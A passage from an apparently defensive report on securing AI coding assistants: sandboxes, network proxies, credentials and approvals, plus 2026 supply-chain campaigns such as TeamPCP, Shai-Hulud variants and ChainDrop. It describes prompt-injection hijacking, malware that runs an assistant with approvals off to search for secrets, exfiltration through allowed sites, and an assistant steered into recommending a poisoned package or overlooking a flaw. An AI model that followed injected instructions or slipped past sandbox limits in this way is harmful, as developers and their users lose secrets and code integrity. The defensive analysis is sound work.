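Isolation matters because an assistant that passes every check can still do harm. Nobody had tampered with the agent that sorted issues for Cline, yet in Khan's copy of the project it installed a stranger's package because of an issue title. Limiting the agent's access would have reduced what the stranger gained.

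Most assistants can isolate commands with a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system places on a running command and everything it starts. The assistant applies permission rules before a command runs, based mainly on the command's text, so a developer who lets it run the project's tests also allows whatever the test files do. The sandbox still limits those files because, according to Anthropic, it applies "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

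### Files and networks

Limiting where an assistant can write protects the rest of the computer from deletion and tampering, but keeping it from reading secrets takes a separate limit. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. By default, commands can still read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, so the user has to list the ones to protect. According to OpenAI, Codex users can also make chosen files unreadable while allowing changes to the project.

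A sandbox has to protect the assistant's settings too. Otherwise, a hijacked assistant could edit them to give itself more access for the next command, much as the Copilot flaw described earlier let an injection turn on automatic approval. Claude Code therefore stops sandboxed commands from changing its settings, skills and hooks, even inside the project folder.

The sandbox limits network access by removing the command's direct connection. Requests must instead go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of allowed sites. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the site's name and does not inspect the encrypted traffic. An attacker can therefore send data out through any allowed site that accepts uploads from strangers, and Anthropic warns that allowing all of github.com can make this possible.

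Guidance from the University of Cambridge recommends starting with a short list of sites and keeping it in the project's repository. Each new site then appears in a proposed change, where a colleague can question it.

File and network limits depend on each other. A hijacked assistant can send out any key it can read unless its network access is limited, and it may be able to regain that access by altering the system if there are no file limits.

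### Credentials, identities and logs

A stolen credential is useful only while it is valid, and only for what it permits. The second wave of the Nx attack relied on GitHub tokens that were still valid more than a day after their theft. Tokens that expired after an hour would have been useless by then. But malware can use a token immediately, as the TanStack attackers' code did, so tokens should have narrow permissions as well as expire quickly. A token that covers a single project can't expose the developer's other projects.

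Some sandboxes keep the real credential away from the commands that use it. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* describes how Copilot gives a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of the developer's GitHub token. When the command sends the placeholder to an approved site, a proxy replaces it with the real token. Malware that copies the placeholder can't use it from another computer. But malware inside the sandbox can still use the token's permissions by sending requests through the proxy.

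An assistant can also have its own account instead of using the developer's. The company can then limit or disable that account without locking out the developer, and its records will show whether the developer or the assistant made a change. With a shared account, a hijacked assistant might approve a stranger's malicious change in the developer's name. Build systems need the same separation. Cline's nightly test versions and regular releases, for example, should have had separate publishing credentials.

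Logs help investigators reconstruct an attack, though they don't prevent one. Gumbley and Ryan recommend logging an agent's file changes, dependency changes and network calls to MCP servers.

Codex can export a log of approval decisions and tool results, but only if the user turns this on, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. By default, the log omits the text of prompts, which can contain source code and sensitive data. Logs are also a target for attackers, one of whom found working credentials in Cursor's session records.

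### What approval adds

Microsoft explains that approval controls whether an action may run, while a sandbox limits what the action can reach once it is running. Approval is most useful for actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing a release or deleting a database. A sandbox that allows access to a cloud service usually can't distinguish harmless requests from destructive ones. Stopping the agent afterward does not reverse the commands it has completed.

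Microsoft advises developers to check the actual command, account and destination, not just the agent's explanation. This is sound advice because an honest explanation can still be based on forged information, as it was in Choi and colleagues' data injection tests.

### Three conditions for theft

Isbarov and colleagues use the term "lethal trifecta", which they credit to the programmer Simon Willison, for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Stealing data by prompt injection requires all three.

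A bug report might ask an assistant to attach the project's access keys to its reply. An assistant that never reads strangers' bug reports won't receive the request, and one without access to the keys has nothing to attach. An assistant that can't post replies or connect to outside sites may find the keys but can't send them out.

Whether it is best to remove an agent's access to secrets, the network or untrusted content depends on its job. An agent that sorts issues must read text from strangers, so it should have no access to secrets. An agent that works on confidential code may be able to work offline. By default, Codex searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which reduces its exposure to untrusted content. OpenAI still tells users not to trust the results, since indexed pages can also contain hostile instructions.

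Outbound communication is hard to remove because it includes any channel an attacker can read, such as comments on a public GitHub project or requests to an allowed site where the attacker can see what arrives.

Some prompt injection attacks work without this combination, although Isbarov and colleagues call it the precondition for them. In their own test, a hostile instruction file made Claude overlook a flaw in a security module, and the attack took no private data. An injected instruction could also make an offline assistant with no access to secrets delete the project's files or add a vulnerability to its code.

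### What the main assistants do by default

Five leading assistants differ in whether they sandbox commands on a developer's computer by default. The table is based on their makers' documentation from the second half of 2026, except for the Codex entry, which dates from June.

| Assistant | Command sandbox | Network access when the sandbox is on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | No sites allowed at first; new ones need approval |
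| Codex | On | Off |
| GitHub Copilot | Off | Internet access on |
| Gemini CLI | Off | On, under the default macOS profile |
| Cursor | On where the command can run in it | Limited to a built-in list and the user's additions |

Claude Code and Copilot, the two products that respondents to JetBrains' survey used most at work, both leave the sandbox off by default. Companies can require their developers to use it, so the defaults do not show how many people work without one. Claude Code's sandbox does not run directly on Windows, where users need a Linux environment or a container.

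Cursor's *Run Modes* says that since May 2026 the recommended default has been to sandbox commands where possible and have a second model review the others. Cursor's long built-in list of allowed sites includes GitHub, Google's cloud services and the main package registries. Its agent can also read files outside the project without asking. In October 2026 Cursor added a setting that requires approval for this, but left it off by default.

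Gemini CLI relied on approval prompts. Google's *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)* lists tool sandboxing and the hiding of secrets in environment variables as off by default. Google has since retired the program, so these settings matter mainly to people who still have it installed.

#### What the sandbox leaves out

A sandbox for commands may not cover the rest of the assistant. Claude Code's sandbox does not cover its built-in file tools, which follow permission rules, or its hooks and local MCP servers, which run with the user's full access. When a user turns on the sandbox in Copilot's command-line program, it also covers MCP servers by default. Claude Code users can get broader protection by running the whole program in a container, as Anthropic suggests.

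Putting the whole assistant in a container also helps if someone has tampered with the assistant. The harmful extension in Cursor's marketplace ran as soon as the editor loaded it, so a sandbox that Claude Code applied to its own commands would not have contained it. A container that also held the extension and had no access to the home directory would have kept the attacker's key out of the developer's real account.

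Assistants that run in the cloud tend to have stronger isolation. Codex's cloud version runs in a container that OpenAI manages. It downloads dependencies in a setup phase, then removes the user's secrets and normally disconnects the container from the internet before the agent starts. GitHub says Copilot's cloud agent runs behind a firewall by default. Cursor gives each cloud agent its own machine, and the agent never asks the user to approve its actions, so that machine's isolation matters more.

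### Evidence from live pipelines

There is little public evidence on how much sandboxing reduces successful attacks. Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox leads to "drastically fewer permission prompts", but the number of prompts measures convenience and would also fall if the assistant stopped asking for permission.

GitInject provides some indirect evidence that sandboxing can block attacks. AgentDojo wrongly predicted eight times that an attack would succeed, and Isbarov and colleagues attribute these errors to sandbox and network limits on the real build machines, which the simulation did not reproduce. They deliberately included attacks that such limits should block, so the result does not show how often sandboxing stops attacks in general.

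The same comparison shows how a sandbox can fail to protect a secret. Three simple attempts to steal a pipeline's GitHub token ran into sandbox or network restrictions. The researchers then found the token in a Git settings file inside the sandbox, where the step that downloads the project had saved it. The agent could read that file without escaping from the sandbox.

### The Nx attack inside a container

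Suppose the developer at the invoicing company runs an assistant in a container on the night of the Nx attack. The container includes the project folder but not the developer's home directory. The only long-lived token in it is the assistant's own login, and its firewall allows connections only to the npm registry and the model provider. The assistant installs a harmful version of Nx, and the install script starts.

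1. The script looks for GitHub and npm tokens and finds none. It also copies the environment variables, but these contain only the few settings that the container needs.
2. It starts the assistant with approval checks turned off and instructs it to search for files that might contain secrets. The search can cover the project but not the developer's SSH keys or cryptocurrency wallets.
3. It tries to upload what it has found to a new public repository. This fails because it has no GitHub token and the firewall blocks GitHub.
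4. It changes the terminal settings so that new sessions will try to shut down the computer. The change affects only the container, which the developer can delete.

The second wave would not have reached this developer either. But malware designed with containers in mind could do more, because several things are still exposed:

- The malware can read the project's source code and any passwords that someone has saved in it.
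- It can steal the assistant's login. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can take Codex credentials from a development container if Codex runs there without its own sandbox.
- It can use any short-lived token in the container until the token expires.
- It can send data to the allowed sites. The npm registry accepts uploads as well as downloads, so an attacker could publish stolen files there from another account. An internal registry that permits only downloads would prevent this.
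- It can change the project's files, which the developer will later use outside the container.
- The container does not protect programs outside it. The Nx Console extension could still download the harmful release on the host machine, and the build pipeline could install it with the pipeline's own credentials.

The defaults in current products would have given less protection than this container. When Copilot's sandbox is on with its default settings, commands can reach the internet, read the registry tokens that package managers store, and use the developer's GitHub token through the proxy. The Nx malware might therefore still have created its public repository and uploaded an npm token to it.

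Codex's cloud version has a different gap, because it installs dependencies during a setup phase that has network access and the user's secrets. If Nx were one of those dependencies, its install script would run before either protection took effect. Blocking install scripts would close this gap for Nx.

### Approval fatigue and lost usefulness

A sandbox can reduce approval fatigue because the assistant can run commands inside it without asking. In a hypothetical day of 200 commands, if 95% worked in the sandbox, the developer would see 10 approval requests instead of 200. The actual proportion will vary with the project.

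Most of the remaining requests are for access beyond the sandbox, so they deserve more attention. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* warns that a Copilot command approved to run outside the sandbox also bypasses the proxy and the placeholders, so it may receive the developer's real credentials. In Claude Code, a rule that lets a command run without asking also lets it run again outside the sandbox if the first attempt fails. A user who added the rule to avoid routine prompts may not expect this. A strict mode prevents these retries.

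A developer may also approve too much because the sandbox gets in the way of ordinary work. Docker and most database drivers do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and installing a package requires network access. Developers can exempt a command, but the exemption may cover more than they realize. For example, if a developer exempts Docker's Compose tool, Claude can write the file that controls what Compose does, then run Compose outside the sandbox. When a command only needs access to one more folder or site, allowing that access is safer than exempting the command.

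A second model can review some actions in place of a person. Codex has an optional reviewer for actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, and it blocks the action if the review fails or times out. Cursor uses small models as reviewers and acknowledges that they can allow unsafe actions or block safe ones. If the agent still judges a blocked action to be sensible, Cursor asks the user. Automated review reduces interruptions, but an attacker who has misled the agent may still get an approval request to a tired developer.

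### Escapes and configuration mistakes

A container shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel may be able to escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and usually provides stronger isolation, but it needs more memory and setup. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* recommends gVisor as the strongest isolation that Gemini CLI supports. gVisor handles a container's requests to the operating system in a separate program, which reduces the container's contact with the host's kernel.

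Even an ordinary container makes an attack harder, because an attacker who could have stolen a key with a well-worded bug report would also need a way out of the container. Since an attacker might still escape, it makes sense to keep valuable secrets off the host machine, but that risk is not a good reason to run the assistant without a sandbox.

Configuration mistakes, like the one that left Mythos 5 connected to the internet in the PyPI incident, are probably a more common problem. Sandboxes can also fail without the user noticing. If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, it runs commands without one by default, whereas Copilot's desktop app blocks them.

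A project may also include its own sandbox settings. In Claude Code and Cursor, these can give commands more access than the user's settings would, unless an administrator has locked the relevant rules. A company that relies on a sandbox should therefore set the important rules centrally and test them, for example by checking that the assistant fails when it tries to write to a forbidden folder or connect to a forbidden site.

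### Harm that leaves through the project

A coding assistant has to change the project's files to be useful, and the developer will eventually open, run or publish them outside the sandbox. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, Docker's sandboxes work directly on the developer's files by default, so changes appear on the host machine immediately.

Some of these files can run commands. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) describes a self-spreading program called Miasma, which affected 121 repositories. In one project, a single commit added a program that stole credentials and five files whose only purpose was to start it. The campaign used configuration files for coding assistants, editors and package managers. Some took effect when a developer opened the folder or started an assistant, usually after a trust prompt that SafeDep says developers click through without reading.

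A hijacked assistant could create the same kind of file inside a container, and the file could take effect when the developer opens the project on the host. Claude Code and Cursor stop sandboxed commands from changing the project's VS Code settings. OpenAI's list of protected folders for Codex covers the settings for Codex and Git, but not VS Code. A sandbox can't protect every file that might run a command, because developers expect the assistant to edit some of them, such as build scripts and dependency lists.

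A hijacked assistant could also add a vulnerability to ordinary code. It could remove a password check from the invoicing program without leaving its folder, using the network or stealing anything. The flaw would then reach customers through the developer's commit.

Reviewing the changes is the main defense against this. Microsoft advises developers to look for new files as well as edited ones, because the editor's list of changes can miss those the assistant made through commands. They should also check the test results themselves instead of relying on the agent's claim that the work is finished. Reviewers will still miss some subtle flaws, especially if agents write much of the code.

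A company can also keep publishing credentials out of the assistant's reach and have someone other than the assistant's user approve each release. This prevents a hijacked assistant from publishing on its own, but the reviewer may still approve flawed code.

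## Whether these attacks are now standard methods

A method can be dangerous without being standard. Phishing is standard because unrelated criminals use it every day, buy ready-made kits for it, and would lose something if they gave it up. Attacks involving coding assistants made headlines throughout 2026, but that doesn't show they have reached the same point. A standard method should pass most of these tests:

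1. Attackers have used it in at least three separate campaigns. A campaign with a thousand victims counts once.
2. At least three groups with no known connection have used it.
3. People who did not invent the method can get a tool that carries it out.
4. It has an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalog or in ATLAS, a companion catalog of attacks on AI systems.
5. It accounts for at least one in 20 supply-chain attacks.
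6. It gives attackers something they could not get as easily from ordinary malware.

The thresholds are arbitrary, but with lower ones a single group and one imitator could make a method standard.

### TeamPCP

The best case for calling these attacks standard is the campaign of one criminal group, TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780. The group emerged in late 2025, according to Cluley in *Shai-Hulud hackers*, but the people behind it may have been active for longer. Mascellino (2026) reports in *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* that the security company Oligo linked TeamPCP to servers that criminals had used since 2020 for cryptojacking (mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers).

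In March 2026 the group compromised Trivy, a popular program that scans software for known flaws. Build pipelines often run such scanners automatically on machines that hold the pipeline's credentials, so a tampered scanner can steal credentials from many companies at once.

TeamPCP also claimed responsibility for compromising the AI tool LiteLLM and projects belonging to the security company Checkmarx. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the attackers got in through malicious pull requests and compromised PyPI packages, then added a program that stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens from build machines. Mitchell reports that they sometimes abused a GitHub trigger that can give a workflow access to a project's secrets when an outsider opens a pull request.

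LiteLLM is a gateway that companies use to send requests to several AI providers, so it handles access keys for all of them. Cluley writes that the Trivy compromise led to breaches at LiteLLM and at Mercor, an AI recruitment company. The security company CloudSEK found that the attack on LiteLLM's own code collected secrets from more than 2,500 organizations.

#### The worm

From April, TeamPCP also used a worm, a program that spreads on its own. It was a later version of the Shai-Hulud worm that appeared on npm in September 2025, and researchers often call it Mini Shai-Hulud. SecurityWeek, a security news site, attributes this later version to TeamPCP.

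Worms of this family automate the familiar attack that uses a stolen publishing token. According to *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026), they search each infected machine for credentials and add themselves to every package those credentials let them publish.

SC Media's *TeamPCP releases 'vibe coded' Shai-Hulud source code, issues challenge* explains that the original worm uploaded stolen data to GitHub in a form that anyone could decode. TeamPCP's version encrypted the data so that only the group could read it, and also sent data to the group's own server.

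The group also had a credential stealer that Google calls Dustmaker. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that Dustmaker takes tokens from the memory of GitHub's build machines, and that the group used such tokens to publish packages that passed automated trust checks. SecurityWeek lists the TanStack attack among the group's operations. The malicious packages in that attack had valid provenance.

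#### Files in assistants' folders

Malware is often designed for persistence, which means staying on a machine after a restart or after the victim removes the program that delivered it. Dustmaker persists partly by adding or changing files in the hidden project folders where coding assistants keep their settings. Google's analysts think this helps it avoid detection, because developers expect their tools to create such files.

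Uninstalling the poisoned package leaves behind the settings file it delivered, which can still start the attacker's program. If the malware has also saved the file to the shared project, everyone who downloads the project receives it. Anyone cleaning up after such an attack therefore has to search projects as well as installed packages.

Miasma, a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, used this method widely. SafeDep identifies it as the worm in the Red Hat packages that an attacker published around the start of June. Across the campaign, SafeDep found seven kinds of configuration file that started the same harmful program. They belonged to Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code, and the package managers npm, Composer (PHP), and Bundler (Ruby).

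In the project that SafeDep examined most closely, the change looked like a routine dependency update by GitHub's automation. The harmful program was more than 4 MB, too large for GitHub's code search to index, so investigators searching GitHub could find the small configuration files but not the program they started.

It is uncertain whether TeamPCP ran Miasma, because the source code of TeamPCP's worm was public by June and someone else could have built the variant. The evidence that TeamPCP itself planted files in assistants' folders comes from Google's analysis of Dustmaker.

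#### What the group did with the credentials

TeamPCP made money from the credentials it stole by working with other criminals. The threat intelligence company Dataminr reports that TeamPCP supplied credentials to a ransomware operation called Vect and to LAPSUS$, an extortion group. By 15 April, Vect was publishing the names of victims it had reached with those credentials.

The group also sold credentials for AI tools. A buyer can use a stolen AI account at the victim's expense, and if the provider notices the misuse, it will probably block the victim's account first. Other criminals already go to some trouble to get cheap, anonymous access to models, so demand for these credentials is likely to be steady.

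On 26 August 2026, Australian police charged two men whom they described as principal members of the syndicate. Police estimated that the attacks had compromised more than 1,000 organizations and stolen over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 GB of data.

### The worm's source code and its imitators

On 12 May, someone published the worm's source code on GitHub, with detailed instructions and a message from TeamPCP that encouraged others to use it. GitHub removed the original repositories, but people had already made copies.

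Two days later, Gooding (2026) reported in *TeamPCP and BreachForums Launch $1,000 Contest for Supply Chain Attacks* that TeamPCP and a criminal forum were offering a prize for the biggest package compromise using Shai-Hulud. The prize was tiny compared with what a large set of stolen credentials could earn, so the organizers may have mainly wanted publicity, or enough imitators to make their own attacks harder to identify.

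The first copycat attacks were small. The security company OX Security initially saw no attacks using the released code. About a week after the release, it found four npm packages by one author that contained credential stealers. Only one of them included Shai-Hulud code, and its name was a misspelling of chalk-template, a real package.

A much larger attack followed in August, when a worm called ChainDrop began in the release process of keyv, an npm package with 154 million downloads a week. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) reports that the worm spread to 444 packages and that the attackers published 2,212 malicious releases. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the affected packages had more than two billion combined installs a month. Like other download counts, this figure does not show how many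 machines ran the malware.

ChainDrop also added itself to configuration files for Claude Code, VS Code and GitHub Copilot. Unlike an earlier version of Shai-Hulud, it received commands through the public Ethereum blockchain, which defenders cannot shut down as they could an ordinary server.

The worms continued after the Australian arrests. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September, after a gap of 111 days, the security company Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases. A month later, an attacker put a Shai-Hulud worm into version 0.5.144 of the tensorlake package, according to *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (The Hacker News, 2026).

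These later attacks suggest that other people are now using the code, but members of TeamPCP who are still free could also be responsible. Similar code in two attacks was good evidence of a single group before the release, but now it shows little more than that both attackers had a copy. This makes it harder to tell whether independent groups are using these methods.

Trent describes worms that spread through packages as ordinary, and the repeated attacks support that. But most of what these worms do does not involve coding assistants.

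### What depended on AI

If none of TeamPCP's victims had installed an AI coding assistant, the group could still have compromised Trivy, stolen publishing tokens, spread its worm and sold the credentials to ransomware gangs. It would have had fewer hiding places and one less type of credential to sell.

The files in assistants' folders worked without a language model having to read them or follow any instructions. In Miasma, the Claude Code file contained the same command as the files for Composer and Bundler, and the assistant's local program ran it just as a package manager would. This is an old technique applied to a new program, although the extra hiding place gives an attacker some advantage, especially if the victim checks only the package manager's files.

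The theft of AI credentials is similar. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) reports that a variant from early August searched 469 places for credentials, up from 189 in earlier versions. These places included configuration files for AI tools, cloud services and build systems. The malware reads the AI tools' files like any others, and AI matters only because the keys are valuable.

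AI may also have helped to write the worm. SC Media described the released code in a headline as "vibe coded", meaning that a person produced it mainly by instructing a language model. If so, a model may have saved the group some work, but a competent programmer could have adapted the original Shai-Hulud without one.

Google's analysts also argue that demand for AI tools has created many new open-source components for attackers to target, and that developers who work faster with assistants probably examine packages less carefully. Both effects are plausible but difficult to measure. They would make supply-chain attacks easier even if no attacker ever interacted with an assistant.

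#### An assistant that recommended a poisoned package

A case from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, depended more directly on an assistant. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026), an attacker took over an active assistant session at an unnamed software company. The assistant recommended software that the attacker had poisoned, and someone accepted the recommendation.

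The attacker then used the developer's session to install a credential stealer through a poisoned PyPI package and stole GitHub tokens. Next, the attacker released Shai-Hulud into about 100 of the company's internal repositories, where it took source code and more secrets. The attacker also poisoned a package under the company's name, and a second employee installed it.

The attack needed AI only for the recommendation. Developers who trust an assistant might accept a package from it more readily than from a stranger. The rest of the attack was much like TeamPCP's, with stolen tokens and a worm.

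In its public account, Mandiant does not say how the attacker took over the session. If the attacker used prompt injection, this was a hijacking in the sense used here, but the attacker might instead have stolen a login or controlled the developer's computer. With either of those methods, the main security failure would have happened before the attacker used the assistant to deceive the developer. Mandiant also omits the date and the victim's name, so outsiders cannot investigate further.

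Another worm, SANDWORM_MODE, was designed to spread through assistants. *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (Antipov, 2026) reports that this npm worm steals developers' keys and uses a fake MCP server to infect Claude, Cursor and VS Code. As with other malicious MCP servers, the attack depends on AI only if it works through the text the server gives the model.

### Google's assessments during 2026

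Google wrote in its May report that it had continued since February to see attackers move from early AI-assisted operations to using models on an industrial scale. In March, Mandiant said that during 2025 attackers had gone from using AI mainly to speed up their work to using language models inside malware and during live attacks.

But Google Threat Intelligence Group also concluded in May that attackers had "not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities" against the core defenses of the leading models. The attackers instead relied on "traditional supply chain tactics", such as adding malware to popular libraries and distributing altered configuration files. The analysts considered the models highly resilient and saw more weakness in the software around them, including connectors and skills.

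Jailbreaks can still work, since Talos found that determined users often got past refusals. Google's finding seems to concern attempts to compromise a model or its central protections, which attackers rarely need to do if they can steal a token or mislead the model with an ordinary lie. Google sells AI models, so it has some interest in describing them as resilient, but the TeamPCP campaign fits its conclusion.

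According to the May report, attackers used AI most often for research and troubleshooting, much like other users. One group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and check whether code for exploiting them worked. Google also identified what it believed was the first case of criminals using AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

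Coker reports that by September, Google was calling coding tools a primary target. Google cited the large supply-chain attacks of 2025 and early 2026, with TeamPCP as its main example, and predicted that others would copy the group because of its success and the release of its code. That report also covered the theft of thousands of credentials in under six hours. On another server, Google found a system for managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services, so TeamPCP was probably not the only group collecting such keys.

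The threshold in Google Threat Intelligence Group's November report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, involved attackers' own agents rather than their victims' assistants. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, describes a system that compared popular web applications before and after security fixes to identify the flaw, then wrote and ran an exploit. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers run the whole process without a person involved.

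Several groups, including criminals and suspected Chinese spies, were also using open-source AI tools made for security testing. The best known was ARTEX. The FBI said in an alert on 13 November that attackers had used it since at least August against organizations in finance, government, healthcare and other fields.

These tools would pass most of the six tests. Different kinds of attackers have used them repeatedly, anyone can download them, and they are faster than a person. But an attacker who runs ARTEX against an unpatched web server isn't exploiting a coding assistant or the software supply chain. Google wrote in November that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with attackers still getting in through stolen credentials and unpatched systems.

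Markovic also reports that attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may have contributed to that increase, but these numbers alone are not enough to determine how much. Meanwhile, defenders were receiving many AI-written exploits that did not work.

### Amazon and the North Korean attacks

On 29 July 2026, Amazon linked several attacks on popular npm packages to one group working for North Korea. AWS says in *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* that generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that AI helps the attackers disguise their malware.

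The attacks affected the packages axios, debug, chalk and typo-crypto over about two years. Amazon attributed them to North Korea's Sapphire Sleet with only medium confidence, according to SC Media's *Amazon attributes axios, debug, chalk NPM attacks to DPRK's Sapphire Sleet*. MeriTalk's *Amazon Links North Korea to Open Source Software Attacks* reports that no one had publicly linked all four to the same attacker before.

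The axios attack shows how much an attacker can achieve without using a victim's AI coding assistant. According to Mitchell, the attackers tricked a maintainer into giving them control of an account, then added a malicious dependency to the package. npm users download axios more than 100 million times a week. The harmful versions were available for less than three hours, but Google helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries.

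AI could help such attackers make their packages look more legitimate, but this would only improve an ordinary disguise. Amazon describes attackers as only "beginning to probe" AI-based code systems, which is far from regular use.

Google attributes the axios attack to a group it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, while Amazon's report points to Sapphire Sleet. If both companies are right, these are two names for the same attackers. SC Media lists several more names for Sapphire Sleet, so someone counting names across companies' reports could easily mistake one group for half a dozen.

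### The problem with counting

Mitchell reports that OpenSSF identified about 15 times as many malicious packages in 2025 as in 2024, an increase of 1,444%.

One campaign can produce an enormous number of packages. AWS describes a single token-farming campaign, in which people publish junk packages in bulk to collect cryptocurrency rewards, that accounted for more than 150,000. It is unclear whether OpenSSF's figures include it, but a simple example shows how much it could matter. Suppose OpenSSF had counted 200,000 malicious packages in 2025, including 150,000 from this campaign. The count for 2024 would then have been about 12,950:

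200,000 ÷ 15.44 ≈ 12,950

Without the campaign, the 2025 count would have been 50,000, a rise of about 286%. That is still large, but only a fifth of the headline increase. The total of 200,000 is invented, so this example shows only how much one campaign could change the percentage.

Sources also differ on the size of a single attack. The Russian-language article gives 444 packages for ChainDrop, whereas TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cites Aikido's count of more than 1,300. The attack could add 1, 444, more than 1,300 or 2,212 to a total, depending on whether the total counts incidents, packages or releases and whose data it uses.

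None of these figures measures how many attacks involved a coding assistant. To make a useful estimate, researchers would start with a representative set of supply-chain attacks, chosen without regard to AI, and then establish what role an assistant played in each. They would often struggle to establish this because, although they can recover a malicious package from a registry, there may be no record of the conversation that led someone to install it. They could therefore miss an assistant's role, or exaggerate it because of publicity about AI.

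### The case for skepticism

A skeptic could argue that the apparent trend consists of a few cases that many sources have described. TeamPCP is prominent in Google's May, July and September reports, the Australian police statement, and the blogs of numerous security companies. ChainDrop is sometimes called the Keyv-linked worm and sometimes a Shai-Hulud variant. A reader could easily count one campaign several times.

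Most of the companies publishing these accounts also sell protection against the attacks. SafeDep, Aikido, Socket and StepSecurity sell security tools for developers, and Google and Amazon sell security services alongside their cloud services. They have reason to investigate attacks involving AI before other attacks and to emphasize AI in their headlines.

That is a reason to distrust their summaries more than their technical findings. Malicious packages are public, at least until a registry removes them, and rival companies often examine the same code. For example, several teams independently analyzed Shai-Hulud. The Mandiant case is harder to check because only Mandiant and its customer have the evidence. It is also one of the few cases in which an assistant's recommendation mattered.

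The skeptical argument is also weaker for some methods than for others. Even if all the reports about TeamPCP count as one case, attackers have planted files in assistants' folders in at least three separate campaigns: TeamPCP's own, Miasma and ChainDrop. TeamPCP could also be responsible for the other two, but defenders would still know to check those folders if a single group kept using the method.

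### How each method scores

The table covers five of the six tests. It leaves out each method's share of all attacks because there is no sound basis for estimating it. The MITRE column shows whether Google matched the method to an ATT&CK or ATLAS entry in its May report.

| Method | Three campaigns | Three separate groups | Reusable tools | Google's MITRE tables | Gain over ordinary malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
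| Tampered assistants and add-ons | Yes | Probably | Partly | Yes | Small: a popular disguise |
| Files in assistants' folders | Yes | Unclear | Probably | No | Some: a place few people check |
| Theft of AI credentials | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | None: ordinary theft of a new target |
| Poisoned coding models | No | No | Unclear | No | Unknown |
| Hijacking by prompt injection | Attempts only | Unclear | Unclear | No | Potentially large |
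| Malware that prompts a victim's assistant | No | No | No | No | Small in the Nx attack |
| Jailbreaks for the attacker's own work | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Speed, though how much is disputed |
| Packages designed for assistants to choose | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Unmeasured |

The MITRE test is the least useful because an entry in MITRE's ATLAS shows that a method is well understood, but not that it is common. ATLAS accepts techniques that researchers have demonstrated but criminals may never have used. Google matched TeamPCP's work to an ATLAS entry for compromised AI software, and the use of false personas to an entry for jailbreaks. ATLAS also includes prompt injection and poisoned training data. Google's tables cover only what its analysts had observed, so a "no" on this test does not mean that MITRE lacks an entry.

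Jailbreaking an AI model to get help with an attack has the strongest case for being called a standard method. Anthropic, Google and Talos each found different attackers doing this, from lone criminals to state-sponsored groups. However, the victim of such an attack may not use a coding assistant at all.

Tampered assistants and add-ons also score well. Attackers have altered Amazon Q, Cline and the Claude Code extension and published malicious skills and MCP servers, and one group is unlikely to have been behind all of these. This category scores low on gain because most of the attacks had little need for a model.

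Packages designed for assistants are harder to score because their purpose is uncertain. The attackers behind PromptMink and the nearly 800 npm packages published in August may have been trying to deceive people as much as assistants.

Of these attacks, prompt injection has the widest gap between what it could do and what attackers are known to have done with it. It could give an attacker access to a build pipeline or a developer's machine without a stolen credential, but neither the Cline release nor the function-color attempt is a confirmed success.

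One likely reason is that attackers have had easier options. TeamPCP found hundreds of thousands of credentials with ordinary malware, and whoever attacked axios only had to deceive one maintainer. If short-lived tokens and approved releases make stolen credentials less useful, attackers will have more reason to work on prompt injection, even if assistants have become better at resisting it.
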